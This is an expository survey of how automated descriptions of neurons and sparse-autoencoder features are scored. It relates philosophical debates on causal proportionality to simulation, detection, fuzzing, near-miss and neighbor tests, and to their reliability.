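Questions about causes usually contain an unspoken "rather than". Sophie pecked because the chip was scarlet rather than blue, but not because it was scarlet rather than crimson. In *Against proportionality* (2012), Shapiro and Sober use this contrast to argue against proportionality, both as a rule about what causal claims mean and as a rule of conversation. Once the speaker has said "rather than blue", there is little wrong with citing the chip's being scarlet as the cause.

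We also explain an effect in contrast to some alternative. Take the feature from the previous section that is active on all dogs and most active on Dalmatians. It is active on a text rather than inactive because the text mentions a dog, but its activation is 9 rather than 4 because the dog is a Dalmatian. Detection scoring ignores activation strength and simulation scoring does not, so "dogs" could be at the right level for detection but too broad for simulation.

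Shapiro and Sober also describe a quantity Y that depends on X, where X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. Suppose X is 3. Under a strict rule against unnecessary detail, we would have to replace "Y is 6 because X is 3" with "Y is 6 because X is 3 or 22", which hardly seems better. Woodward accepted the point and dropped parsimony from his definition. Rubenstein notes the drawback that the definition now gives no reason to prefer the general description "over 1,000 kg" to the exact weight on the platform. Blanchard is not convinced that the example justifies dropping parsimony.

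Woodward answers that proportionality permits general variables but doesn't require them, and that in practice we never know the exact physical causes. This answer is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can record every activation, so a maximally detailed account is always available. A short description then has to be justified by what a reader can use.

### Too many variables to choose from

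Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's approach fails because it lets almost anything count as a variable. Her first example is a variable with the values "scarlet" and "cyan". Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so changes in the variable match changes in her pecking exactly, and the definition gives no reason to prefer "red" to "scarlet".

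Requiring the variable to cover every circumstance that would make Sophie peck or not peck is the obvious repair, but it produces causes that tell us very little about what actually happened. Suppose she would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. The variable that covers most is then "a red chip, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". The requirement nearly always leads to a list like this, because nearly every event could have come about in many ways.

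Franklin-Hall then tries adding stability, a preference for relationships that depend on fewer background conditions. Red works only if there is light, and food may work only if the air carries its smell. The list depends on all such conditions at once, which seems to make it less stable, but the conditions can be written into the variable itself, such as "a red chip in good light, or food in moving air", and so on. The resulting variable is perfectly stable and even less informative. She concludes that the theory needs a limit on which variables can be candidates.

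Blanchard replies that the list omits useful information. Nobody fed or tickled Sophie, so changing the chip to blue and doing nothing else would have prevented the peck. We learn this from "because the chip was red" but not from the list, which leaves open that the cause was tickling and wrongly suggests that preventing the tickling might have made a difference. Blanchard therefore thinks adding alternatives improves an explanation only when they exclude one another, as colors do. Food and tickling can occur alongside a red chip, so adding them doesn't improve the explanation.

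The reply is about explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, Blanchard thinks a list of all the causes is appropriate. The same distinction applies to polysemantic neurons. If a neuron is active on legal clauses and on recipes, "legal clauses or recipes" describes the neuron well but is a poor explanation of why it was active on a particular contract. An auditor investigating one output needs an explanation of that case.

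Other philosophers want to exclude such lists by requiring causes to be natural, meaning that they correspond to real divisions in the world. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the second half of Rubenstein's survey, gives a counterexample from Verónica Gómez Sánchez. Suppose Sophie pecks at red things and yellow things. "Red or yellow" looks like a mere list. Now suppose physicists discover that all red or yellow objects, and no others, reflect a kind of photon that Sophie's eyes do not detect. The category has become more natural, but it explains her pecking no better than before.

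A related proposal is that causes should be cohesive, meaning that the cases a cause covers should resemble one another. Its defenders disagree about whether the cases should be alike in their fundamental physics or in terms of a higher-level science such as psychology. A similar question arises when describing a network, because texts that seem unrelated to a reader may produce similar activations in the network.

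### Causes that travel together, and causes that back each other up

A dropped coin makes a certain sound because of its size and shape, not its monetary value. Yet if its value had been different, it would probably have sounded different, because mints make coins of different values in different sizes. Rubenstein uses this case, also from Gómez Sánchez, to show that some definitions of proportionality fail to rule out an irrelevant property when it is reliably correlated with the real cause.

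The coin's value is like "in song lyrics" in the "stop" example. We need to change one property and leave the other alone, which is why the definition of an intervention forbids changing anything else directly. For example, if a government doubled the value of existing coins by decree, the coins would sound the same as before. In a text, though, it can be hard to change one property without disturbing several others.

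Even a clean intervention can mislead an experimenter when two causes are each sufficient for an effect. Suppose someone shows Sophie the red chip and tickles her at the same time, and either would make her peck. She still pecks if the chip is turned blue, so an experimenter might conclude that color is irrelevant. Philosophers generally reply that color counts as a cause because changing it would have mattered without the tickling, but they disagree about which hypothetical changes in circumstances are legitimate. Similarly, if a prompt contains two phrases that are each enough to produce a behavior, removing only one of them doesn't change the behavior.

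### Depth and explanatory virtues in machine learning

Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock had earlier compared explanations by depth, meaning how many questions they answer about what would have happened if things had been different. Franklin-Hall points out that the more detailed explanation always counts as deeper by this standard. A network's complete weights would count as a very deep explanation because they would let someone work out its response to any input, although no reader could learn much by looking at them.

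Philosophers disagree about whether the usual tools for explaining AI provide explanations at all. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, list Buijsman (2022) among the critics who say that the tools' outputs are nothing like the claims that make up an explanation. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model, but not what the model would have done if those parts had been different. Boge and Mosig are more hopeful, provided that researchers make the outputs testable. A description such as "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" does well on testability because it yields a prediction for any new text.

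In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) combine standards from four traditions in the philosophy of science into one framework for judging explanations of neural networks. They were motivated partly by a case in which two research teams gave incompatible but seemingly valid accounts of how the same model performs the same task. To choose between explanations, they give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that was not available when the explanation was written) and being hard to vary.

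The last of these comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if its author can keep patching it to fit each new result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the score of an explanation E as

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data it was fitted to, and k(E) is its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score.

This score is the negative of the total in the previous section's table of description lengths, if k is the length of a description in bits and −log Acc is replaced by the number of bits needed to list its exceptions. For the sample of 100 texts, "*stop* after *don't*" scores −76. Adding "or *won't*" raises the score to −66, so the narrow description was easy to vary. But the spurious "*stop* in song lyrics" scores higher still, at −53, so requiring a description to be hard to vary doesn't rule it out.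 Fruitfulness is a better test, as long as the new data include "don't stop" outside a lyric.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that explanations based on SAEs are too easy to vary. Some features help reconstruct activations but have little effect on what the model does, so they act as free parameters. Researchers also often enlarge the dictionary of features without a clear justification. This criticism applies to the features themselves, so even a perfectly worded description of such a feature would not answer it.

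It is also unclear how much accuracy people want. When Woodward reviewed the evidence, he knew of only one set of experiments on proportionality, by Lien and Cheng (2000), which found that proportionality strongly influenced people's causal judgments. Kinney and Lombrozo argue in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that people simplify causal relationships even when this loses information, and that Woodward's account implies they shouldn't. People might likewise prefer "tokens beginning with S" to a label that lists every exception.

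### Where the candidates come from

Proportionality lets us compare descriptions by changing the input in ways that make their predictions differ, then keeping the description whose predictions match what happens. But it doesn't supply the descriptions. In *The problem of variable choice* (2016), Woodward defends several criteria for choosing good variables, but someone has to think of a variable before applying them. This step looks easy in Sophie's case because English already has the word "red".

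The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig use to show the value of explanations, is a harder case. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed for no apparent reason. "Lemons" was too broad a cause, since boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it much less effective. It was also too narrow, since synthetic vitamin C works without lemons. Further trials of lemons could have revealed both faults, but nobody could propose "contains vitamin C" as the cause until chemists identified the vitamin in the early 1930s.

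## Scoring descriptions against recorded activations

The easiest way to test a proposed description is to compare it with activations that researchers have already recorded. This requires no new texts and no changes to the model, so it can be done for millions of units. Existing versions of the test differ mainly in which recorded texts they use, which determines the errors they can detect.

### Simulation scoring

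Bills and colleagues graded their GPT-2 descriptions by simulation, which has three steps.

1. Take ten texts from the model's training data: five that activate the neuron most strongly and five at random.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and have it predict how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predictions s and the recorded activations a, over all tokens:

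r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²).

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. Only the pattern matters, so predictions that are half the true value everywhere still score 1.

The test includes the texts with the strongest activations because a small random sample might contain no activating text. Paulo and colleagues say this reduces noise without simulating hundreds of texts per feature, which would be too expensive. Including these texts also limits what a high score means. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and took such a score to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Texts that activate the neuron more weakly enter the test only by chance, so if a neuron is active on all dogs but most active on Dalmatians, the description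 "Dalmatians" can get a perfect score.

### Why a broad description scores well

Simulation scoring penalizes overly broad descriptions even less. Huang and colleagues show this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but that the explainer describes as "2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, the description would have a precision of 0.5.

In simulation scoring, all five of the strongest texts contain "2000", and the description fits them. Only a random text containing "2001" can expose the error. If p is the share of texts that contain "2001", the chance of meeting at least one among five random texts is

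1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, this chance is half a percent, and the description gets a perfect score the other 99.5 percent of the time.

Even when such a text turns up, it lowers the score only slightly. Suppose each of the five strongest texts contains "2000" once, with the same activation each time. If the random texts contain one "2001", GPT-4 predicts activity on six tokens and is right about five. Nearly all the other tokens are inactive, as predicted, so the correlation is close to √(5/6), or 0.91. The score would fall below 0.8 only if at least three of the five random texts mentioned 2001.

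A test built from random texts would need about 3,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of including a single "2001". Huang and colleagues instead build their test from texts that the description covers, so about half of them contain "2001" and the error is obvious.

### An audit of the best-scoring descriptions

They applied this approach to 300 neurons, picked at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 percent valid, and removed the rest.

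The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), averaged 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the original descriptions did carry information about their neurons. But these descriptions were for the top 0.6 percent of neurons in GPT-2, and on average they still missed half of what activated those neurons.

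The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. So the audit can't show whether a neuron that scored 0.9 has a better description than one that scored 0.2. The audit also counts any activation above zero as active, but weak activations have little effect on a simulation score. Part of the missing recall may therefore come from texts that barely activate the neuron.

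Some errors show that a description is at the wrong level of abstraction. One neuron was described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but when Huang and colleagues replaced words like "negligible" and "tiny" with "drastic" and "enormous", it responded about as strongly. A more accurate description would have mentioned the size or importance of a change, whether large or small. They found similar antonyms in at least 6 of the 100 descriptions with recall errors that they inspected. Another neuron was described as "days of the week", but a preceding "on" seemed to matter as much as the day. The neuron was active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and the days it did not respond to had no "on" before them. Most recall errors, however, involved texts with no clear relation to the description, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

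Some descriptions were also too vague to grade with confidence. More than 30 percent of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not cover lasagna. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not cover question marks. Every scoring method that uses a language model depends on how that model interprets such phrases, so the same description can get different scores from different models.

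### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues simplified the scorer's task by treating a description as a classifier that separates activating texts from the rest. They did this because an SAE feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it is active at all.

In detection scoring, the scorer reads the description with five texts at a time and decides whether each one activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the tokens that activate the feature. The incorrect examples are activating texts with marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. If the description is about positions in American football, a mark on "tight end" is correct and a mark on "about" is incorrect.

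Suppose half the texts in a detection test activate the feature and the other half are random inactive ones. A scorer that applies the description perfectly will then get, on average, a share of

(R + 1 − q) / 2

right, where R is the description's recall and q is the share of inactive texts that it covers. The "stop" example shows the consequences. Let the 100 texts containing "stop" belong to a collection of 20,000, which also includes 400 song lyrics. The feature is active on 20 texts, all of them lyrics, which is one text in a thousand. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active on even less of their data.

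| Description | Precision | Recall | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.998 | 1 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Stop" in song lyrics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Song lyrics | 0.05 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Despite its low precision, "the word *stop*" loses only 0.002 in detection score. It covers just 80 of the 19,980 inactive texts, and even a test with 100 inactive texts has a two-in-three chance of including none of them. The narrow description loses a hundred times as much because it misses 40 percent of the activating texts, which make up half of the test. An explainer trained or tuned to raise its detection score would learn to favor descriptions that are too broad over ones that are too narrow.

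Fuzzing can't detect this error because every text in the test activates the feature, and in those texts "stop" is always the right word to mark. It does detect the problem with "song lyrics", because any marked word in a lyric fits that description, so the scorer accepts both correct and incorrect marks.

Real tests often contain far fewer random texts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) grades each description on 14 texts: 2 with the strongest activations, 10 sampled with a preference for stronger activations, and 2 random ones. The chance that either random text contained "stop" would be below 1 percent. If the other 12 texts all activate the feature, a scorer that called every text active would be right about 86 percent of the texts without reading the description.

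Paulo and colleagues compared the scoring methods on 600 features. Simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing, which also works at the level of tokens, and 0.44 with detection. The correlation was 0.33 with embedding scoring, in which a small model turns the description and each text into lists of numbers, and the score depends on whether the description is closer to the activating texts than to the others. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the methods may measure different qualities of a description, which fits the table above, but noise in the scores would also lower the correlations.

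### Which examples the explainer reads

The same team used these scores to find out which texts an explainer should see. They scored descriptions of more than 500 features. For each feature, they used 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive texts. The table shows the median scores.

| Texts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
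| Strongest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Even spread over activation levels | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The narrow descriptions from the strongest activations were less accurate on weakly activating texts but more accurate on inactive ones. The differences in the medians are small, and embedding scores reverse the order. Scores vary much more from feature to feature, with the middle half of the detection scores running from about 0.62 to 0.85 whichever texts the explainer was given.

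The choice of which texts to give the explainer can matter a great deal for a single feature. One feature in Gemma 2 9B is most active on the word "buffer". When the explainer was given only the texts with the strongest activations, it described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things, which scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. When it was given a random selection, it wrote a longer description that added cushions, zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.95 and 0.93. But the activating texts that Paulo and colleagues print also include "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon. The feature seems to respond mainly to the letters "buff", a pattern that neither description mentions, even though the second scored 0.93 in detection.

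Another feature shows the opposite problem. When given the feature's strongest activations, the explainer wrote a description about food, leftovers and the pleasure of eating, which scored 0.89 on both tests. When given random activating texts, it wrote a vague description about tokens that come before or after prepositions and articles. This scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, barely above chance. Detection caught this description because it covers almost any text, which makes q in the formula above close to 1. Random texts expose only extremely broad descriptions. "The word *stop*" is too broad by a factor of five but covers only half a percent of the collection, so random texts rarely expose it.

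These difficulties persisted with better explainers. Median scores rose when the explainer was given 40 texts instead of 10 (from 0.71 to 0.74 in detection) but did not rise further with 60. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the open model Llama 3.1 70B and a human all wrote descriptions with median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75. When a smaller model did the scoring, the score for the same kind of description fell from 0.74 to 0.69. Scores may be limited by the features themselves, by the scorer, or by the 32-token extracts, which hide patterns that span longer passages.

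### How repeatable the scores are

A score is useful for choosing between descriptions only if it stays about the same when the test is repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means the change made no difference, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives results for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

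| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores were stable when only the wording of a description changed. Fuzzing scores were not, which is worrying because the test should depend on what a description means. All three kinds of score were unstable when the texts were randomly redrawn. Changes between text sources are harder to interpret, because a feature for programming terms may deserve different scores on GitHub code and on Wikipedia, but scores also agreed poorly between two general collections of web text.

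These numbers exaggerate the noise if most features have similar true scores, because there is then little lasting difference between features to detect. Each condition covered at most 267 features, and one model, Gemini Flash, did all the scoring. Still, anyone deciding whether to trust a label from a single score should first repeat the test on fresh draws.

Average scores are much steadier than scores for individual features. Mean detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found the description score in SAEBench similarly steady, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 across five runs on one SAE with different random seeds. Errors in the feature scores largely cancel out when averaged, so the average can be repeatable even when the individual scores are not.

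A repeatable average can also measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked other SAEBench tests on artificial activations made from known features, and advises against using two of them. The description score could not be checked this way, because the artificial features have no texts to describe. It also did not separate four similar SAEs once Chanin accounted for differences between training runs.

### High scores for random components

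A high description score does not by itself show that an SAE has found concepts the model really uses, because SAEs with random parts can score almost as high. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with such baselines. In the most successful baseline, every feature starts with a random direction and has to stay close to it throughout training. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each SAE from the texts that activated them most strongly, then classified 50 activating and 50 random inactive texts per feature. The baseline scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

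The directions were not fully random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which left up to 36 percent of its squared length free to change. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, trained without this limit. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues had earlier scored an SAE with no training at all, and its medians were close to chance, at 0.55 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection. Together, these results suggest that a trained encoder is enough to give most features a pattern that a language model can describe, even if their directions are nearly arbitrary.

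In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of Pythia language models, rather than the SAE, and trained ordinary SAEs on the resulting activations. Fuzzing scores for these features were often close to those for the real models, particularly in the larger ones. In a control, they gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, so the model received different inputs for the same word, and scores fell to about chance.

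A network with random weights still responds to "stop" in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature that is active on "stop". The description "the word *stop*" is then correct, and its high score is justified. Heap and colleagues found that features of randomized models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. The scores did not reflect this difference.

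These experiments are a stronger criticism of the SAEs than of the descriptions, because a description can match a feature perfectly even if the language model doesn't use that feature. They also mean that a high average score can come from thousands of single-word features, whose descriptions are easy to get right. Someone comparing two SAEs by this average could therefore prefer the one with less abstract features.

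### Reading two scores together

Detection and fuzzing fail in different ways, so comparing their scores may help diagnose what is wrong with a description. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows researchers 20 activating texts for each feature, along with descriptions from three language models and each description's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. Kim, Lee and colleagues interpret a low fuzzing score with a high detection score as a sign that the explainer understood the general context but overlooked the particular tokens. "Song lyrics" in the table above fits this interpretation, scoring 0.99 on detection and 0.50 on fuzzing.

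The opposite mistake, naming the right token but ignoring the context, leaves hardly any gap between the two scores. The description "the word *stop*" does this and scores almost 1 on both tests. Kim and colleagues offer their interpretation of the gap as guidance and did not test how often it is right. Fuzzing's instability is another reason for caution, since rewording a description might close the gap or open one.

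Three interpretability researchers tried the tool, spending about two hours each sorting 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. They inspected a small number by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Two gave the scores little or no weight, and the third consulted them but never changed a verdict as a result.

Kim and colleagues also classified the features by scores alone and compared the results with labels that one author had given 233 features with help from a language model. Some of these features were noisy, meaning that their activating texts had no coherent pattern. Classifying by scores identified only 10 percent of the noisy features and misclassified 58 percent of them as well explained, while the three researchers' labels identified between 67 and 87 percent. Scores did better on the well-explained features, identifying 84 percent of them compared with 55 to 75 percent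 for the researchers, and their overall accuracy was only slightly lower. These percentages are rough because the reference labels are one author's judgment, but they suggest that a high score is weak evidence that a feature has a coherent meaning.

Some failures did not show up in the scores of any single feature. One researcher found a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description looked faithful, and the researcher saw the odd boundary between them only by comparing the texts that activated each one.

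### Searching the recorded texts

Recorded text could support stricter tests than these. An evaluator could search the collection for texts that fit a description and check how many activate the unit, rather than relying on random texts to contradict the description. For "the word *stop*", the search would return 100 texts, and checking a handful would be enough to show that most are inactive. Paulo and colleagues suggest texts that activate similar features as another source of difficult inactive texts.

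A purity score, which van der Ben and colleagues also tested, partly does this. A language model labels ordinary texts by whether they contain the described concept, and the score depends on whether the texts labeled as containing it have the highest activations. The random draw of texts accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in scores on both language models. If a concept is rare, a modest sample contains too few examples of it to judge.

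When a description names a word, a text search can find every instance. Finding every instance of "sarcastic praise" would require a language model to read the whole collection, which was 10 million tokens for Paulo and colleagues, and to repeat this for each of perhaps a million features. Evaluators could do this for a few features that matter to a safety audit, but a whole catalog would take too much computation.

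A search of recorded activations, however thorough, can refute a description but can confirm it only for text like that in the collection. The spurious description "*stop* in song lyrics" would still pass, because no recorded text contradicts it. One researcher who tried DECODE wanted to type in a new sentence and see whether the feature was active, which is not possible with recorded activations alone.

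## Testing with near-miss texts and similar features

Random inactive texts seldom reveal that a description is too broad, because few of them come close to fitting it. Near-miss texts are a harder test because they closely resemble activating texts but don't activate the unit. A description that covers them is therefore too broad.

Such errors aren't rare. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* reports a manual check of 50 descriptions from Delphi, the standard software for labeling SAE features, in which 38 percent failed. Only some of these were too broad or too narrow. Others were factually wrong, hard to read, or about a feature's inputs when the feature concerned the model's output.

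### Where near-miss texts come from

An evaluator can find near-miss texts by comparing the texts themselves. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the evaluator picks inactive texts whose numbers are close to those of the activating ones. The evaluator can also use the SAE to find a feature similar to the one under test, then take texts that activate the similar feature.

These sources can produce very different tests. In the collection of 20,000 texts from the "stop" example, the feature is inactive on 80 traffic reports that contain "stop" and on 380 song lyrics that don't. Choosing texts that activate a feature for bus stops might turn up the traffic reports, while choosing texts by similarity might turn up those lyrics because of their style. The table gives detection scores for tests in which half the texts activate the feature and the rest come from one of three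 sources.

| Description | Random inactive texts | Traffic reports with "stop" | Lyrics without "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 0.998 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Song lyrics | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Stop" in song lyrics | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each set of near-miss texts reveals the error in one broad description but gives the other a perfect score. A near-miss text reveals an error only if it resembles the activating texts in the respect that the description gets wrong, so evaluators who don't know the error in advance should use near-miss texts from several sources. None of the sources changes the narrow description's score, because its error is that it misses some activating texts. The spurious description passes all three versions of the test.

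Near-miss scores can also make a small error look serious. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts about dogs and inactive on 10 about wolves. The description "dogs and wolves" has a precision of 0.99 in that collection. If the inactive half of a test is all texts about wolves, the same description scores 0.50, no better than guessing. The test shows that the description is too broad, but its score doesn't measure how often the description will be wrong on ordinary text.

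### Neighbor scoring

In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, tested explanations with near-miss texts taken from similar features. Its researchers compared features by their decoder directions, the lists of numbers that features contribute to a reconstruction. For each feature, they found the ten others with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They used the texts that activated these neighbors most strongly as the inactive texts in a detection test.

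Accuracy fell from above 80 percent to about chance, then rose again as the researchers moved to more distant neighbors. They concluded that the descriptions were not precise enough to distinguish similar contexts. They added that the drop was not entirely due to scorer error, because similar features are often active on the same text and the researchers had not removed those cases.

Suppose an SAE has one feature for dogs and another for Dalmatians. A text about a Dalmatian activates both. If the evaluator takes that text from the Dalmatian feature's examples and assumes the dog feature is inactive on it, the correct description "dogs" loses a point for matching it.

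The reported figures limit how much of the drop shared activity can explain. Accuracy is the average of the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. For this average to exceed 80 percent, the scorer must have accepted more than 60 percent of the activating texts. When accuracy is at chance, the scorer accepts the neighbors' texts as often as the activating ones. So for shared activity to account for the whole drop, more than about 60 percent of the neighbors' texts would have to activate the tested feature too. That is possible for very close neighbors, but EleutherAI did not measure it. Accuracy recovers with distance, but this doesn't show how much of the drop shared activity caused, because distant neighbors are both easier to distinguish and less likely to be active on the same text.

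The remedy is to keep only texts on which the tested feature is inactive. In the example, this would remove the Dalmatian texts from the test for "dogs". Texts about poodles, which activate the dog feature but not the Dalmatian one, would show that "dogs" is too broad a description of the Dalmatian feature.

Neighbor tests also depend on which neighbors the SAE contains. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points, and only 44 to 68 percent of the features in one had a close match in another. The same description could therefore be tested against harder near-miss texts in one SAE than in another. Decoder directions can also mislead. In many models, most of the variation in activations lies along a single direction, and about 1 percent of features point partly along it. That alone can make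 two of these features look similar, even if they activate on different texts.

### Revising a description that fails

A near-miss text that refutes a description can also help repair it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) combine a harder test with a new way of writing descriptions. They argue that existing descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. To expose descriptions that are too broad, they test them on sentences that resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature.

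For the second, they replace the single free-form sentence with a structured description made of components. If a feature is active on legal clauses and on recipes, one sentence covering both is likely to be vague, such as "formal instructions". Separate components for the two patterns can each be specific, and an evaluator can see which component is wrong when the description fails.

The third part is an iterative procedure that refines descriptions in the form of a tree. The tree can hold several descriptions at once, which is useful because one failure usually allows several repairs. In the "stop" example, the traffic report "the next stop" refutes "the word *stop*". The repair could be "*stop* as a verb", "*stop* after a negative" or "*stop* in song lyrics". Keeping only one of these might mean keeping the wrong one, so the tree can retain all three until more texts arrive. "Buses stop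 here" would then eliminate the first. The third would remain as long as every activating text was a lyric.

Ma and colleagues found that the structured format and the tree-based procedure both improved the descriptions, and that near-miss negatives revealed biases in existing methods. Combining near-miss negatives with components makes sense because the negatives lead the explainer to narrow a description by adding conditions, while components let it widen the description by adding patterns. With near-miss negatives alone, an explainer might describe one pattern of a polysemantic unit very exactly and leave out the rest.

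But each round of revision fits the description more closely to the near-miss texts already in use, so success on those texts becomes weaker evidence for the description. The final version needs to be tested on near-miss texts that weren't used to write it.

### One label on many features

Besides supplying difficult texts, similar features raise the question of whether a reader could tell from a description which feature it belongs to. McCann (2026) argues in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that even accurate descriptions often do not identify a single feature. McCann calls this descriptive collision. One description fits several units, which is the reverse of polysemanticity.

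McCann examined labels that experts had written by hand for 722 SAE features of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels came from an earlier project on sparse feature circuits, which are networks of features that work together on a task. The 722 features had only 235 different labels, and 593 features (82.1 percent) shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 features, "plural animate nouns" on 36 and "promotes singular verbs" on 25.

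Information theory gives a way to express how much a label narrows the choice. Picking one feature out of N takes log₂ N bits, which is 9.50 bits for 722 features. If nₐ features carry label a, the information that labels supply on average is

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ,

with the sum running over the different labels. The result is 6.65 bits. The missing 2.85 bits mean that a reader who knows the label is still, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the missing bits, or about a third.

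The practical problem is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. McCann counts identical labels across layers and across both models, and of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. Someone looking up a feature usually knows its model and layer, so the label doesn't need to include them. Even within one location, though, some labels are not unique. In McCann's breakdown, the 101 "plural nouns" features are spread across 18 combinations of layer and model component, an average of more than five in each, and all ten features labeled "she" are in a single combination.

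The collection is also an unusual sample. Most of the common labels concern singular and plural forms or gender, as one would expect if researchers chose features for their role in a few grammatical tasks. A random sample of 722 features would cover more topics and probably contain fewer repeated labels, but a complete dictionary has many more features that could share a label. The count is also slightly inconsistent, since McCann lists 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia and mentions one duplicate, which should leave 746 features, not 722.

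Some of the lost detail was available in the original data. The experts added notes to 70 features, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Features labeled "plural nouns" have notes limiting them to algebra, to scientific contexts, or mainly to the objects of prepositions. The short label is too broad for these features, and software that keeps only the label loses the condition given in the note.

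McCann attributes the repeated labels to their brevity, arguing that there are far fewer short labels than features. The labels average three words. But three words from a 10,000-word vocabulary can carry about 40 bits, and telling a million features apart takes only 20, so there are enough possible labels even if most combinations of words are nonsense. A better explanation is that people reuse a few familiar phrases, much as they call a Dalmatian a dog. Some of the features may also have the same function, as McCann acknowledges, in which case the repeated label would give readers accurate information about the model.

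### Is telling features apart a separate requirement?

McCann proves that detection scores cannot reveal a collision if two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts, because both features get the same score. But if they are active on the same texts outside the test set as well, no description of their inputs could distinguish them.

When two features are active on different texts, the same label can't be right about both. If one feature is active on plural nouns in general and another only on plural nouns in algebra, "plural nouns" has low precision for the second. Near-miss texts that activate only the first feature, such as those with plural nouns outside algebra, would expose this error.

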